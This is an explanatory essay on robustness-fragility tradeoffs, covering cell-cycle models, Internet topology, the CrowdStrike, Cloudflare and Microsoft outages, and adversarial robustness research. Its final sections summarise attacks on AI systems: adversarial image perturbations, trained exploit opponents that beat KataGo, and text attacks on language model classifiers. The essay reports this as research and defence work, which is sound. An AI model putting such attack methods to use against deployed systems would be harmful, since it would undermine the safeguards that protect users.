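Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, looked for HOT inside single cells. The cell cycle is the sequence in which a cell grows, copies its DNA and divides. Proteins called cyclins drive it by switching on partner enzymes, the CDKs, and the cell can stop at several checkpoints if something is wrong. Nayak and colleagues reasoned that if the cycle is a HOT system, a few of its steps should be very fragile, and these should include steps whose faults lead to cancer and steps that effective drugs target.

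They took three published models, each a set of equations for how protein levels change, and made 150 to 500 versions of each by randomly raising or lowering every parameter by up to a factor of ten. In each version they calculated how strongly a small change in each parameter altered the protein levels as a whole. They then averaged the results, ranked the parameters and counted how many of the top parameters accounted for 95 per cent of the total sensitivity. The table also shows how many parameters would be needed to reach 95 per cent if they all mattered equally.

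| Model | Parameters | Needed for 95% of sensitivity | Needed if all mattered equally | Among the most fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before DNA copying | 44 | 29 | 42 | Switching of CDC25, an enzyme that activates CDKs; production of cyclin E |
| DNA-damage checkpoint before division | 40 | 13 | 38 | Activation of the cyclin B–CDK1 pair by CDC25 |
| Whole cycle | 74 | 57 | 71 | Overall efficiency of protein production; production of cyclin B |

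Only the DNA-damage checkpoint depends mainly on a few steps. In the other two models, sensitivity is only moderately more concentrated than it would be if every parameter mattered equally. The rankings barely changed with the numerical method or the size of the random changes, and 10 of the 11 steps that the models shared ranked similarly.

Nayak and colleagues then searched the medical literature and found drugs aimed at many of the fragile steps. Flavopiridol, which blocks CDKs, was in 52 active early-stage trials. Another drug, which blocks CDK2 and its partner cyclin E, had reached a first trial in ovarian cancer. Drugs against CDC25, which ranked highest in the first model, were still in the laboratory.

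Nayak and colleagues call this comparison anecdotal, and it is weak evidence for HOT. They didn't count the drugs aimed at robust steps. Flavopiridol blocks several CDKs at once, so it would match almost any ranking that put one of them near the top. A trial shows only that researchers thought a target promising. Palbociclib, which US regulators approved for breast cancer in 2015, blocks CDK4 and CDK6, the partners of cyclin D. Nayak and colleagues had classed the steps involving these proteins as robust or only moderately sensitive.

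A more basic problem with the test is that Nayak and colleagues had no untuned network for comparison, and some parameters matter more than others in almost any network. HOT predicts that cells withstand disturbances they have often met better than ones they have rarely met, but the test varied every parameter in the same random way. This kind of analysis can show which steps a model depends on, and so suggest laboratory experiments, but it can't show that evolution made those steps fragile in exchange for robustness elsewhere.

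The model also cannot show that a living cell depends on the same steps. Mice without CDK2 are born healthy, and mice can survive the loss of either one of their two cyclin E genes, although losing both is fatal before birth. Nayak and colleagues suggest that other proteins may take over, which would make the animal more robust than the model.

### Does evolution optimize?

Applying HOT to living things requires assuming that natural selection tunes them roughly as a forester tunes a forest. Hamant (2024) rejects this assumption in *Debunking the idea of biological optimisation*, arguing that natural selection has no goal and works more like a series of stress tests. Hamant attributes the robustness of plants to their inefficiency. They capture less than 2 per cent of the energy in sunlight, and many of their internal processes are random, slow or duplicated.

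The low figure for sunlight doesn't settle the question, because a plant could capture energy poorly and still be close to the best available design for surviving and reproducing. A designer who feared bad years would also build something that looked wasteful in good ones, just as Newman, Girvan and Farmer's cautious forester accepts a lower yield. Hamant holds that high robustness is incompatible with high efficiency, and Carlson and Doyle's advice to back off from the peak is similar. Much of the disagreement is about what is being optimized.

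Inefficiency doesn't always make an organism more robust, either. A tree that loses leaves to insects benefits from having spare ones, but not from the sunlight it fails to capture. Hamant's essay is a short argument without new data, so it can't establish how much of a plant's waste is useful slack. It is still a good warning against assuming that every feature of an organism must be the best solution to some problem.

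Carlson and Doyle's approach doesn't require every organism to be finely tuned. Stromberg and Carlson describe an earlier model, by Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, in which simple simulated organisms mutated and competed. Both specialists and generalists evolved, and the specialists flourished in ordinary conditions but were occasionally wiped out by rare events. How finely tuned a population looks may therefore depend on how long ago the last such event occurred.

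Wensink and Cohen (2022), in *The Danaid Theory of Aging*, raise a different objection. Biologists often explain ageing as a tradeoff in which an animal that puts more resources into reproduction has less left for repair. Wensink and Cohen accept that such tradeoffs exist but argue that some bodies could not maintain themselves fully however many resources they put into repair, for example because they can't repair damage they can't detect. If that is true of the thymus, part of the immune system's decline does not result from a tradeoff that makes the body stronger in some other way. Wensink and Cohen concede that their theory makes few specific predictions, which makes it hard to test.

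### Different parts that can do the same job

If other proteins can stand in for CDK2, they need not be exact copies of it. Biologists use "degeneracy" to describe parts that differ but can do the same job in some conditions. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) gives the example of glucose, which cells can break down by glycolysis or by the pentose phosphate pathway. Each pathway can substitute for the other if necessary, although their products differ.

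Whitacre explains why partial overlap can be more useful than identical spares. Suppose a hospital has a surgical ward with one spare nurse, a general ward with just enough nurses and an emergency ward that is suddenly one short. If each nurse can work on only one ward, the spare surgical nurse is no help. But if some nurses can do both surgical and general work, and others both general and emergency work, a general nurse can move to the emergency ward and the spare surgical nurse can take their place. All three wards are then covered without extra staff, and nobody had to foresee which would run short, though this would still fail if all three were short at once.

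Whitacre describes simulations in which some systems had groups of identical proteins and others, with the same total capacity, had proteins with partly overlapping functions (degeneracy). Both kinds withstood mutations, but only the degenerate systems could also readily evolve new traits. The simulations were abstract and the paper is an opinion piece, so how much of the robustness of real organisms comes from degeneracy remains unknown. Whitacre suggests that degeneracy may be one way evolution produces HOT systems, and doesn't present it as a rival to HOT. Even so, degeneracy gives organisms some protection against hazards that past selection never tuned them for.

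Whitacre notes that planners usually remove this kind of overlap, because a system is easier to understand and control when each part has one job. They add identical spares instead, which don't protect against a shared fault like the one on Ariane 5. The X-29's analogue backups used different control laws, so they were closer to the biological approach.

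## The Internet and its defences

The Internet copes with missing parts much as Whitacre's hospital does, by rerouting work. Routers, the machines that pass data between networks, learn from their neighbours which routes are open and send traffic around any router that fails. Engineers agree that this works well but have disagreed about what would break it.

### Hubs in the middle or at the edge

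Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, located the Internet's weakness in its hubs. They studied scale-free networks, in which the number of links per node follows a power law, so most nodes have few links and a handful have a great many. In a simulated scale-free network of 10,000 nodes, removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random left the average shortest path between the others unchanged, because nearly all the removed nodes had few links. Removing the best-connected 5 per cent doubled it. In a comparison network where every node had roughly the same number of links, the choice of which nodes to remove made little difference.

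Their map of the Internet, with 6,209 nodes, behaved like the scale-free network. Removing 2.5 per cent of the nodes at random did not change the average path length, but removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled it. When about 3 per cent of the best-connected nodes were removed, the network broke into disconnected pieces.

In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (2005), Doyle, Alderson and colleagues replied that engineers don't lay out routers and cables like this. They examined Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network, because its operators published exact details of every router and link. Fast long-distance links joined routers in 11 cities, and none of these routers had many connections. Routers with many connections were only in local networks at the edge. Commercial providers keep such details secret, but Doyle and colleagues found the same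 pattern in the measurements they could get.

Technical limits and cost justify this layout. A router can process only so much data per second, so one with many links has to run each of them slowly. Long cables are expensive, so engineers gather the traffic of many users with slow connections at the edge and send it across the country over a few fast links.

Doyle and colleagues compared four small networks to show how much layout matters. The networks' routers had the same numbers of links, following a power law, but were arranged differently. The table gives a score, S, for how much the well-connected routers link to one another. Calculating S means multiplying the numbers of links at the two ends of each connection, adding up the products and dividing by the highest possible total. Throughput is the most traffic the network can carry without overloading any router.

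| Network | Arrangement | S | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOTnet | Modelled on Abilene, with the hubs at the edge | 0.34 | 576 gigabits per second |
| SFnet | Hubs in the centre, linked to each other as much as possible | 1.00 | 4.9 gigabits per second |
| RNDnet | Typical of networks that grow at random, with new nodes favouring hubs | 0.61 | Low |
| BADnet | A chain of routers, designed to be poor | 0.33 | Low |

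HOTnet carried almost 120 times as much traffic as SFnet, whose central hubs became bottlenecks. Doyle and colleagues then deleted routers one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss would do the most damage, until about a fifth were gone. SFnet was fragile to the loss of its hubs, as Albert and colleagues would predict. HOTnet held up well, and even after heavy damage it carried more traffic than the undamaged SFnet. Losing a hub at HOTnet's edge cut off only that hub's slow users.

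The comparison shows that a network with a power law doesn't necessarily have hubs in the middle. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, which develops the mathematics of S, proposes reserving the term "scale-free" for networks with both a power law and a high S, where the claim about hubs is true. The comparison is weaker evidence about the real Internet, because HOTnet is a toy model. Doyle and colleagues gave it a power law to match the other networks, but they doubt that real routers follow one.

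The two sides also used different maps. In the one that Albert and colleagues tested, each node was an autonomous system, meaning a whole network under one organisation, such as an Internet provider, as the later review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* confirms. Removing a node from that map means shutting down everything the organisation runs, and a map of routers can't show whether that would be harmless. In a personal statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), Doyle writes that experts have "thoroughly debunked" scale-free accounts of the Internet. That goes further than the 2005 evidence. That evidence is convincing about attacks on individual routers, which is how a saboteur cutting cables would have to work, but a software error can stop a company's entire network in minutes.

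### A few rules that everything shares

Doyle and colleagues placed the real weakness in the protocols, the rules that all the machines follow. These rules handle a component that "fails off", or disappears, much better than one that "fails on", or keeps running but does the wrong thing. If a router falsely announces that it has the best route to a bank's computers, its neighbours accept the announcement and send it the bank's traffic, by the same mechanism that lets them find a way round a dead router. Worms, spam and floods of junk traffic also use the network as its designers intended.

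Doyle's 2026 statement places this in a general theory of layered architecture, in which layers are stacked like the apps, operating system and hardware of a computer. On the Internet, applications such as email are at the top, cables and radio links are at the bottom, and two shared protocols are in between. IP gets each packet of data to the right address, and TCP checks that all the packets arrive. Doyle calls such rules constraints that "deconstrain", because accepting a few fixed rules in the middle frees engineers to change everything above and below.

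If 50 applications had to work directly with 20 kinds of hardware, programmers would need to build 1,000 separate connections. With one shared layer they need only 70, one for each application and one for each kind of hardware. A new application that connects to this layer works on all 20 kinds of hardware, but a fault in the layer can affect all 1,000 combinations. Similarly, a fault in any software that many machines run, including the software that protects them, can affect all of those machines. Alderson and Doyle add that digital hardware has become so reliable that much of the remaining fragility is in software.

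### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early when the computer starts, so it can catch malware that does the same. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program.

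CrowdStrike tested new versions of Falcon at length and released them in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But it sent out update files describing newly discovered attack methods much faster and without stages, to keep up with attackers.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to one of these files. Falcon's definitions listed 21 items that a file could make it check, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every test and every earlier file accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to look it up. On 19 July 2024, a new file required a particular value for that item. Falcon read past the end of its 20-item list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic validator had passed the file because it was written as if the program supplied all 21 items.

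According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file crashed about 8.5 million computers. Withdrawing it protected machines that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and published instructions for repairing machines by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

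CrowdStrike could have avoided most of this with little delay. The faulty file crashed a machine the next time Windows notified Falcon of a message between programs, so a short trial would probably have exposed the problem. If the company had first sent the file to one in a thousand of those 8.5 million machines and waited an hour, about 8,500 would have crashed, and the rest would have received their new protection an hour late. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and lets customers decide when to accept them.

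### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its bot detection uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program. The model relies on a file listing the features, or traits, to consider. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its entire network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

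Cloudflare (2025) describes how the system failed on 18 November. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind the file, as part of work to make it more secure and reliable, and the database began to return duplicate entries. These expanded the file from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200, a limit set partly to stop the software from using too much memory. The program that handles Cloudflare's traffic crashed instead of rejecting the new file and keeping the old one, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. An older version of the program kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away real people.

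The engineers at first suspected an attack, because the network kept failing and recovering and Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, had also gone down by coincidence. The network was recovering intermittently because they were updating the database gradually, so the new file generated every five minutes was good or bad depending on which part of the database it came from. The team took more than two hours to become confident that the file was the cause. By 14:30 they had replaced it with an earlier copy and most traffic was flowing again, and by 17:06 service was back to normal. Cloudflare called it the company's worst outage since 2019. The company had another outage on 5 December, according to ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company.

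In both cases the defence itself failed, and the faulty part failed on, meaning that it kept operating instead of shutting down. The systems that distributed the files worked correctly, so they delivered the fault to every machine they could reach. Each company also trusted its own files too much. Cloudflare now plans to check the files it generates as strictly as data from users.

### Microsoft, November 2026

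On 12 November 2026, a failure at Microsoft cut off email for almost 24 hours (Office Watch, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026) and affected 74 countries (Constantin, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, 2026). The outage shows how an automatic safeguard can spread a failure, although the faulty software was not a security product.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes an Outlook outage to a hidden defect in the version of Windows that runs the email service's gateway servers. The defect made servers stop responding under heavy load. This happened when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft's Teams service had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says this combination was within normal limits and would have done no harm without the defect. As servers dropped out, the system automatically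 moved their traffic to others. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) reports that a containment system also failed.

In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), the engineer Liz Fong-Jones calls this kind of event a cascading failure and compares it to a broken traffic light, which sends cars into the surrounding streets until the whole district is jammed. If ten servers each run at 75 per cent of capacity and one fails, the other nine take over its work and run at 83 per cent. If two fail, the other eight run at 94 per cent. If a third fails, the last seven would have to run at 107 per cent, so they start to fail as well. Sharing the work makes the loss of one or two servers harmless, but it overloads the rest when a third is lost.

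### Speed against testing

The outage at Microsoft came in a week when a bank, an airline and the US air traffic authority also had serious computer trouble. Reuters' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) reports that security experts and US officials suspected hurried fixes as a cause. AI has made software flaws easy to find, and Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier. Companies now install some emergency fixes within hours, often without full testing, so the choice CrowdStrike faced between speed and testing has recurred on a larger scale.

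There is little evidence that hurried fixes caused that week's trouble. Microsoft's defect dated from July, and Fong-Jones sees very little in common between the incidents. Walker reports that Americans sent nearly 6 million complaints to the outage-tracking site Downdetector in the seven days to 16 November, the most in a year, but that the previous 30 days had seen only three major outages, when five is typical. Hurried fixes are still a risk, but companies could probably delay most fixes until they have tested them properly, because attackers are known to have exploited only 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026. It isn't always clear beforehand which fixes can wait.

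Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that a large linear network can't be both highly responsive and insensitive to changes in its links, which seems at first to make this conflict unavoidable. In their model, outside signals enter at a few "driver" nodes, and a network is responsive if these signals strongly affect the whole network. A network is fragile if r, the size of the smallest change in its links that could make it unstable, is low.

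The simplest example is a single node that returns to normal at rate r after a push of size 1. The push fades as e^(−rt), and adding up its square over time gives 1/(2r). A node that is twice as stable therefore responds half as much. For a network of n nodes, of which d are drivers, with links that are equally strong in both directions, the limit is

average responsiveness ≤ (d/n) × 1/(2r).

If the network grows to ten times its size with the same number of drivers, it must become less responsive or more fragile once it reaches this limit. Adding drivers in proportion to the network's size would remove the effect of growth, but a higher r would still lower the limit. Links stronger in one direction loosen the limit, so for networks with such links the result also requires the imbalance to stay bounded as the network grows.

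None of the three outages fits these assumptions. Software that crashes when a file has more than 200 entries is not linear, and a missing 21st item is not a small change in the strength of a link. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had limited time for testing, which is a fixed-budget tradeoff that better automatic tests would ease.

### Depending on one supplier

CrowdStrike's file crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Microsoft said the disruption was wide because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. When such organisations choose the same supplier, their failures are no longer independent.

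Suppose ten hospitals in a region use software from ten different suppliers, and each system is down one day in 100, independently of the others. All ten will almost never be down on the same day, so a hospital in trouble can send its patients elsewhere. Now suppose they all switch to a better supplier, whose system is down only one day in 200 but fails for all of them at once. Each hospital has made a sensible choice and halved its own outages, but on one day in 200 there is nowhere in the region to send a patient. Newman, Girvan and Farmer's cautious forester refuses this kind of trade, in which ordinary losses fall but a rare disaster becomes possible.

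As with the X-29's backup computers, a second system helps most if it works differently from the first. CrowdStrike's file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, so an organisation that ran some essential work on those would have kept that work going. But running two systems costs more, and staff have to know both. Switching away from a supplier during a failure can also be difficult. During Cloudflare's outage, most customers could not log in to their own control panels, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had gone down.

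### Does it matter if repairs take only days?

These systems are fragile because a small disturbance can cause a large loss, even if engineers can repair them within hours or days. But quick repair is a good argument against treating fragility as a forecast of collapse. A service that is down for 24 hours in a year still works 99.7 per cent of the time. Microsoft's customers lost no email, according to Office Watch, and both CrowdStrike and Cloudflare changed their procedures afterwards.

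Recovery was quick partly because much was left intact. Cloudflare had an earlier copy of its file, and CrowdStrike's fault caused an invalid memory read but overwrote nothing. Both outages were also accidents. An attacker who had taken over either company's update system could have sent out a file that erased data, and could have kept interfering with the repairs. The recovery times are therefore a poor guide to how long a hostile outage would last.

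How long a repair may take also depends on what the system is for. Most businesses can manage for a day without email, but a pilot whose X-29 lost all its computers would have had well under a second. An outage that merely inconveniences some users can be an emergency for others. *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that chlorine injured 15 guests at a German theme park hotel after Microsoft's failure blocked the alerts. Restoring the service the next day could not have helped them, but a separate on-site alarm might have.

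## AI models trained to resist known attacks

Like Cloudflare, researchers who try to make AI models robust face attackers who keep changing their methods. The researchers can train a model to withstand a known attack, but someone may then find another that works.

Much of this research uses image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. An attacker can often make a classifier confidently name the wrong object by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Many test their defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks.

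### Training on the worst case

The main defence is adversarial training, in which researchers train a model on pictures altered to fool it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expresses the goal as one problem inside another:

min_θ E [ max_(δ ∈ S) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is an alteration from S, the set of alterations the defender wants the model to withstand. The model's adjustable numbers are θ, its answer is f_θ(x + δ), and the loss L measures how wrong that answer is. The inner step (max) finds the alteration in S that makes the loss largest. The outer step (min) adjusts θ to make this largest loss as small as possible on average (E).

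To train a model to resist attacks, a computer alters each training picture in small steps that increase the model's loss, adjusts the model to do better on the altered picture, and repeats. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that with the usual ten steps, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

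The defender has to choose S before training starts. A common choice allows every colour value in the picture to change by up to 8 levels on its scale of 0 to 255. The changes in S are the disturbances the model is designed for, and the formula gives no weight to any others.

### Does robustness cost ordinary accuracy?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found that adversarial training made models worse at classifying unaltered pictures. Without it, their model classified 92.2 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The table shows the results as they allowed larger alterations in both training and testing.

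| Largest change to any colour value | Ordinary model, altered pictures | Adversarially trained model, altered pictures | Adversarially trained model, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 1.0% | 69.9% | 89.6% |
| 4 levels | 0.1% | 57.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 levels | 0.0% | 41.9% | 79.6% |

Training on a mixture of altered and unaltered pictures at the 8-level limit raised accuracy on unaltered pictures to 84.7 per cent but lowered accuracy on altered ones to 37.6 per cent.

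Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a simple invented problem. A classifier has to guess whether a label is +1 or −1. It has one strong clue, which matches the label 95 per cent of the time, and many weak clues, each a random number that leans very slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction. Their average points to the right label more than 99 per cent of the time. But an attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 can make the average point to the wrong label just as often. The strong clue is always +1 or −1, so a shift that small doesn't change its sign.

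A classifier that uses only one strong clue, which is right in 95 per cent of cases, is 95 per cent accurate whether or not an attacker alters the weak clues. To reach 99 per cent, a classifier must follow the weak clues in at least four-fifths of the cases where the strong clue is wrong. An attacker can create the same disagreement in the cases where the strong clue is right by altering the weak clues. The classifier then follows the weak clues at least four-fifths of the time and is wrong, so its accuracy falls to at most a fifth of 95 per cent, or 19 per cent. More training data would not remove this tradeoff.

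Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real pictures differ from the invented problem because their classes are well separated. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 levels in at least one colour value. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8 levels therefore leaves a training picture at least 46 levels from every training picture in another class. They also proved that if classes are at least twice as far apart as an attack can reach, a classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The proof does not apply to the invented problem, because the bell curves for its two labels overlap.

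The proof assumes complete knowledge of which pictures belong to each class, so it does not show how to build this classifier. Existing methods have to learn the classes from examples, and Yang and colleagues found that they do this badly. One adversarially trained model was right on about 93 per cent of altered training pictures but only 44 per cent of altered new ones. The researchers then tried dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With one robust training method, dropout raised accuracy on altered pictures of house numbers from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent and on unaltered ones from 91.9 to 94.1. An ordinary model with dropout still did better on unaltered pictures, at 96.7 per cent, but the gain on both measures shows that the training method had caused at least part of the gap.

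Later work has improved robustness a great deal, but with very large amounts of computation and data. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures altered by up to 8 levels, compared with the 42 per cent in the table. They trained their best model on 300 million computer-generated pictures. They predicted from the trend across many models that accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best model needed.

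They also estimated that people score only about 90 per cent on these altered pictures, because about a tenth of the pictures no longer look like their original class. Yang and colleagues' ideal classifier would still give such a picture its original label, even if everyone now saw something else. Some of the shortfall from perfect accuracy is therefore due to a fault in the test.

### Protection against one kind of change

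The 8-level limit allows a small change to every pixel in the picture. An attacker could instead make larger changes to a few pixels, or rotate the picture slightly. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one model could resist several of these kinds of change at once.

Tramèr and Boneh started with a problem invented by Tsipras and colleagues, in which a classifier can use one strong clue or many weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong clue withstands a small shift in every clue but fails if an attacker reverses the strong clue with one large change. One that averages the weak clues withstands the large change but fails under the small shifts. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, so none does better than one that always gives the same answer.

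The results were less extreme on real pictures. A model trained on CIFAR-10 to resist small changes across the whole picture, this time limited to 4 levels, classified 71.0 per cent of pictures correctly under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4 per cent when the attacker could choose between those changes and concentrated ones, and to 8.7 per cent when the attacker could choose between those changes and rotating and shifting the picture.

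Comparing the specialized model with an ordinary one shows whether the training created a new weakness. The ordinary model got nothing right when the attacker could choose between small changes everywhere and either alternative. The specialized model had therefore gained a lot of protection against one attack and a little against the others, and had not become more fragile. Training against one kind of change can increase vulnerability to another, as in earlier work that Tramèr and Boneh cite, but a narrow defence does not always have that effect.

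Training on both small changes and concentrated changes raised accuracy from 16.4 to 61.1 per cent when the attacker could pick either kind. Without any conflict between the two, the best possible accuracy would have been 66.2 per cent, the score of a model trained only on concentrated changes, so joint training recovered most of the loss. Tramèr and Boneh used the same network design for all their CIFAR-10 models, so they did not test whether a larger network would have recovered the rest.

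Combining attacks also reduced accuracy. A model trained on both small changes and rotations got 65.7 per cent of pictures right when the attacker had to pick one type of attack for each picture, but 56.0 per cent when the attacker could use weaker versions of both on the same picture.

In experiments on handwritten digits, models trained on three kinds of change appeared to resist all of them. However, the training had partly obscured the information that standard attacks use to find harmful alterations, and attacks that did not need this information cut accuracy to about 50 per cent. This was a mild failure of the defence itself, because it made the models harder to test without making them as robust as they appeared.

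### Learning new attacks without forgetting old ones

A defender can retrain a model whenever someone discovers a new attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with four attacks introduced one after another. The first alters the picture within a limit on the overall size of the change, the second warps it slightly, the third makes small changes across the whole picture, and the fourth alters the colours. The table shows the model's accuracy when they retrained it on only the newest attack each time.

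| Most recent training | Accuracy under the first attack | Accuracy under warping | Accuracy under the worst of the four for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 69.7% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Warping | 45.5% | 54.5% | 5.9% |
| Small changes everywhere | 70.5% | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Colour changes | 66.5% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

After four rounds of training, the model had lost nearly all its protection against warping, unlike the simulated immune system, whose memory cells never died off. An attacker who could choose among the four attacks did almost as well at the end as at the start.

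Training on old attacks along with the new one raised the final worst-case accuracy to 29.4 per cent. Dai and colleagues raised it to 34.9 per cent by adding a training penalty for large changes in the model's internal class scores when a picture is altered. Training from scratch on all four attacks did slightly better, at 37.4 per cent, but took 61 hours instead of 27. On two other sets of pictures, training from scratch also did better than retraining.

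The penalty also helped against attacks that were not used in training. When Dai and colleagues added it while training only on the first attack, accuracy under warping rose from 2.1 to 48.2 per cent, and worst-case accuracy over all four attacks rose from 1.2 to 31.3 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 91.2 to 89.4 per cent, although training took about twice as long. Like Carlson and Doyle's forester, who accepts less than the peak yield, the defender gives up a little ordinary performance for protection against unanticipated threats.

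This protection was limited in a wider test, in which Dai and colleagues compared ten models, each trained on one kind of alteration, against twelve kinds. The models averaged 44 to 52 per cent accuracy across the twelve, but when the attacker could choose the most damaging kind for each picture, the best model got only 8.4 per cent right. *Learning to Verify*, published in November 2026, still lists a difference between the training and test attacks as one reason adversarial training may protect less well.

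### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A robust AI should be easier to build for Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. A perfect player would have no weakness to exploit, so skill and robustness do not conflict as they do in Tsipras and colleagues' invented problem. The best Go programs are also far stronger than any human.

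Superhuman Go programs have a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an AI opponent trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent exploits KataGo's failure to detect when a ring-shaped group of its own stones is in danger. It won 97 per cent of its games against one version of KataGo, though it otherwise plays badly enough for amateurs to beat it. A strong Go player who co-wrote the paper learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

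Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new opponents against each.

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions that contained the dangerous rings. The original opponent then stopped winning. But Tseng and colleagues trained that opponent further against the defended program, and its win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent with only a slight change in strategy. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then loses a much larger battle. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks to the practice games, but Tseng and colleagues trained another opponent that beat the updated program using a larger ring.

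The second defence alternated between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each opponent more than 95 per cent of the time and could still beat earlier ones. But it lost to the final opponent, and to another that had never played any of the intermediate versions.

The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and its developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which does not share that design. The program played at about the level of top human professionals but had the same weakness.

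The table gives the new opponents' results. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and more search steps make it stronger. It becomes superhuman at about 64 steps.

| Defence | New opponent | KataGo's search steps per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
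| Practice from ring and two-stone positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final-round opponent | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer (a new program) | Retrained original opponent | 65,536 | 78% |

The separately trained opponent took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended program, and the final-round opponent took 26 per cent. These percentages understate how much computing power attacking took relative to defending, because they count KataGo's original training. Over the nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to beat them. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, but a defender has to deal with every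 attack because an opponent needs only one that works.

The defences gave some protection beyond the attacks used in training. At 4,096 search steps, the original opponent won 97 per cent of games against the undefended program, whereas the separately trained one won only 4 per cent after the nine rounds. But most of the successful attacks were new versions of the same ring attack. People who understand the attack find these versions about equally easy to handle, while KataGo seems to have learned particular examples. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against itself left the program with a flawed way of judging large groups.

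### Larger models and more computing power

If models fail because they learn particular examples too narrowly, larger models might help. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Most of the models had to classify text, for example as spam or not, after an attacker had added words or symbols to it.

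Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On the spam task, one model was easier to fool than another even though it was more than 50 times as large. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness and often coped better with a new kind of attack. However, each example took more computing power to process, so smaller models used less computing power overall.

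Howe and colleagues also found that if attackers and defenders both doubled their computing power, the attack succeeded more often at every model size they tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Extrapolating to larger models than they tested, they suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

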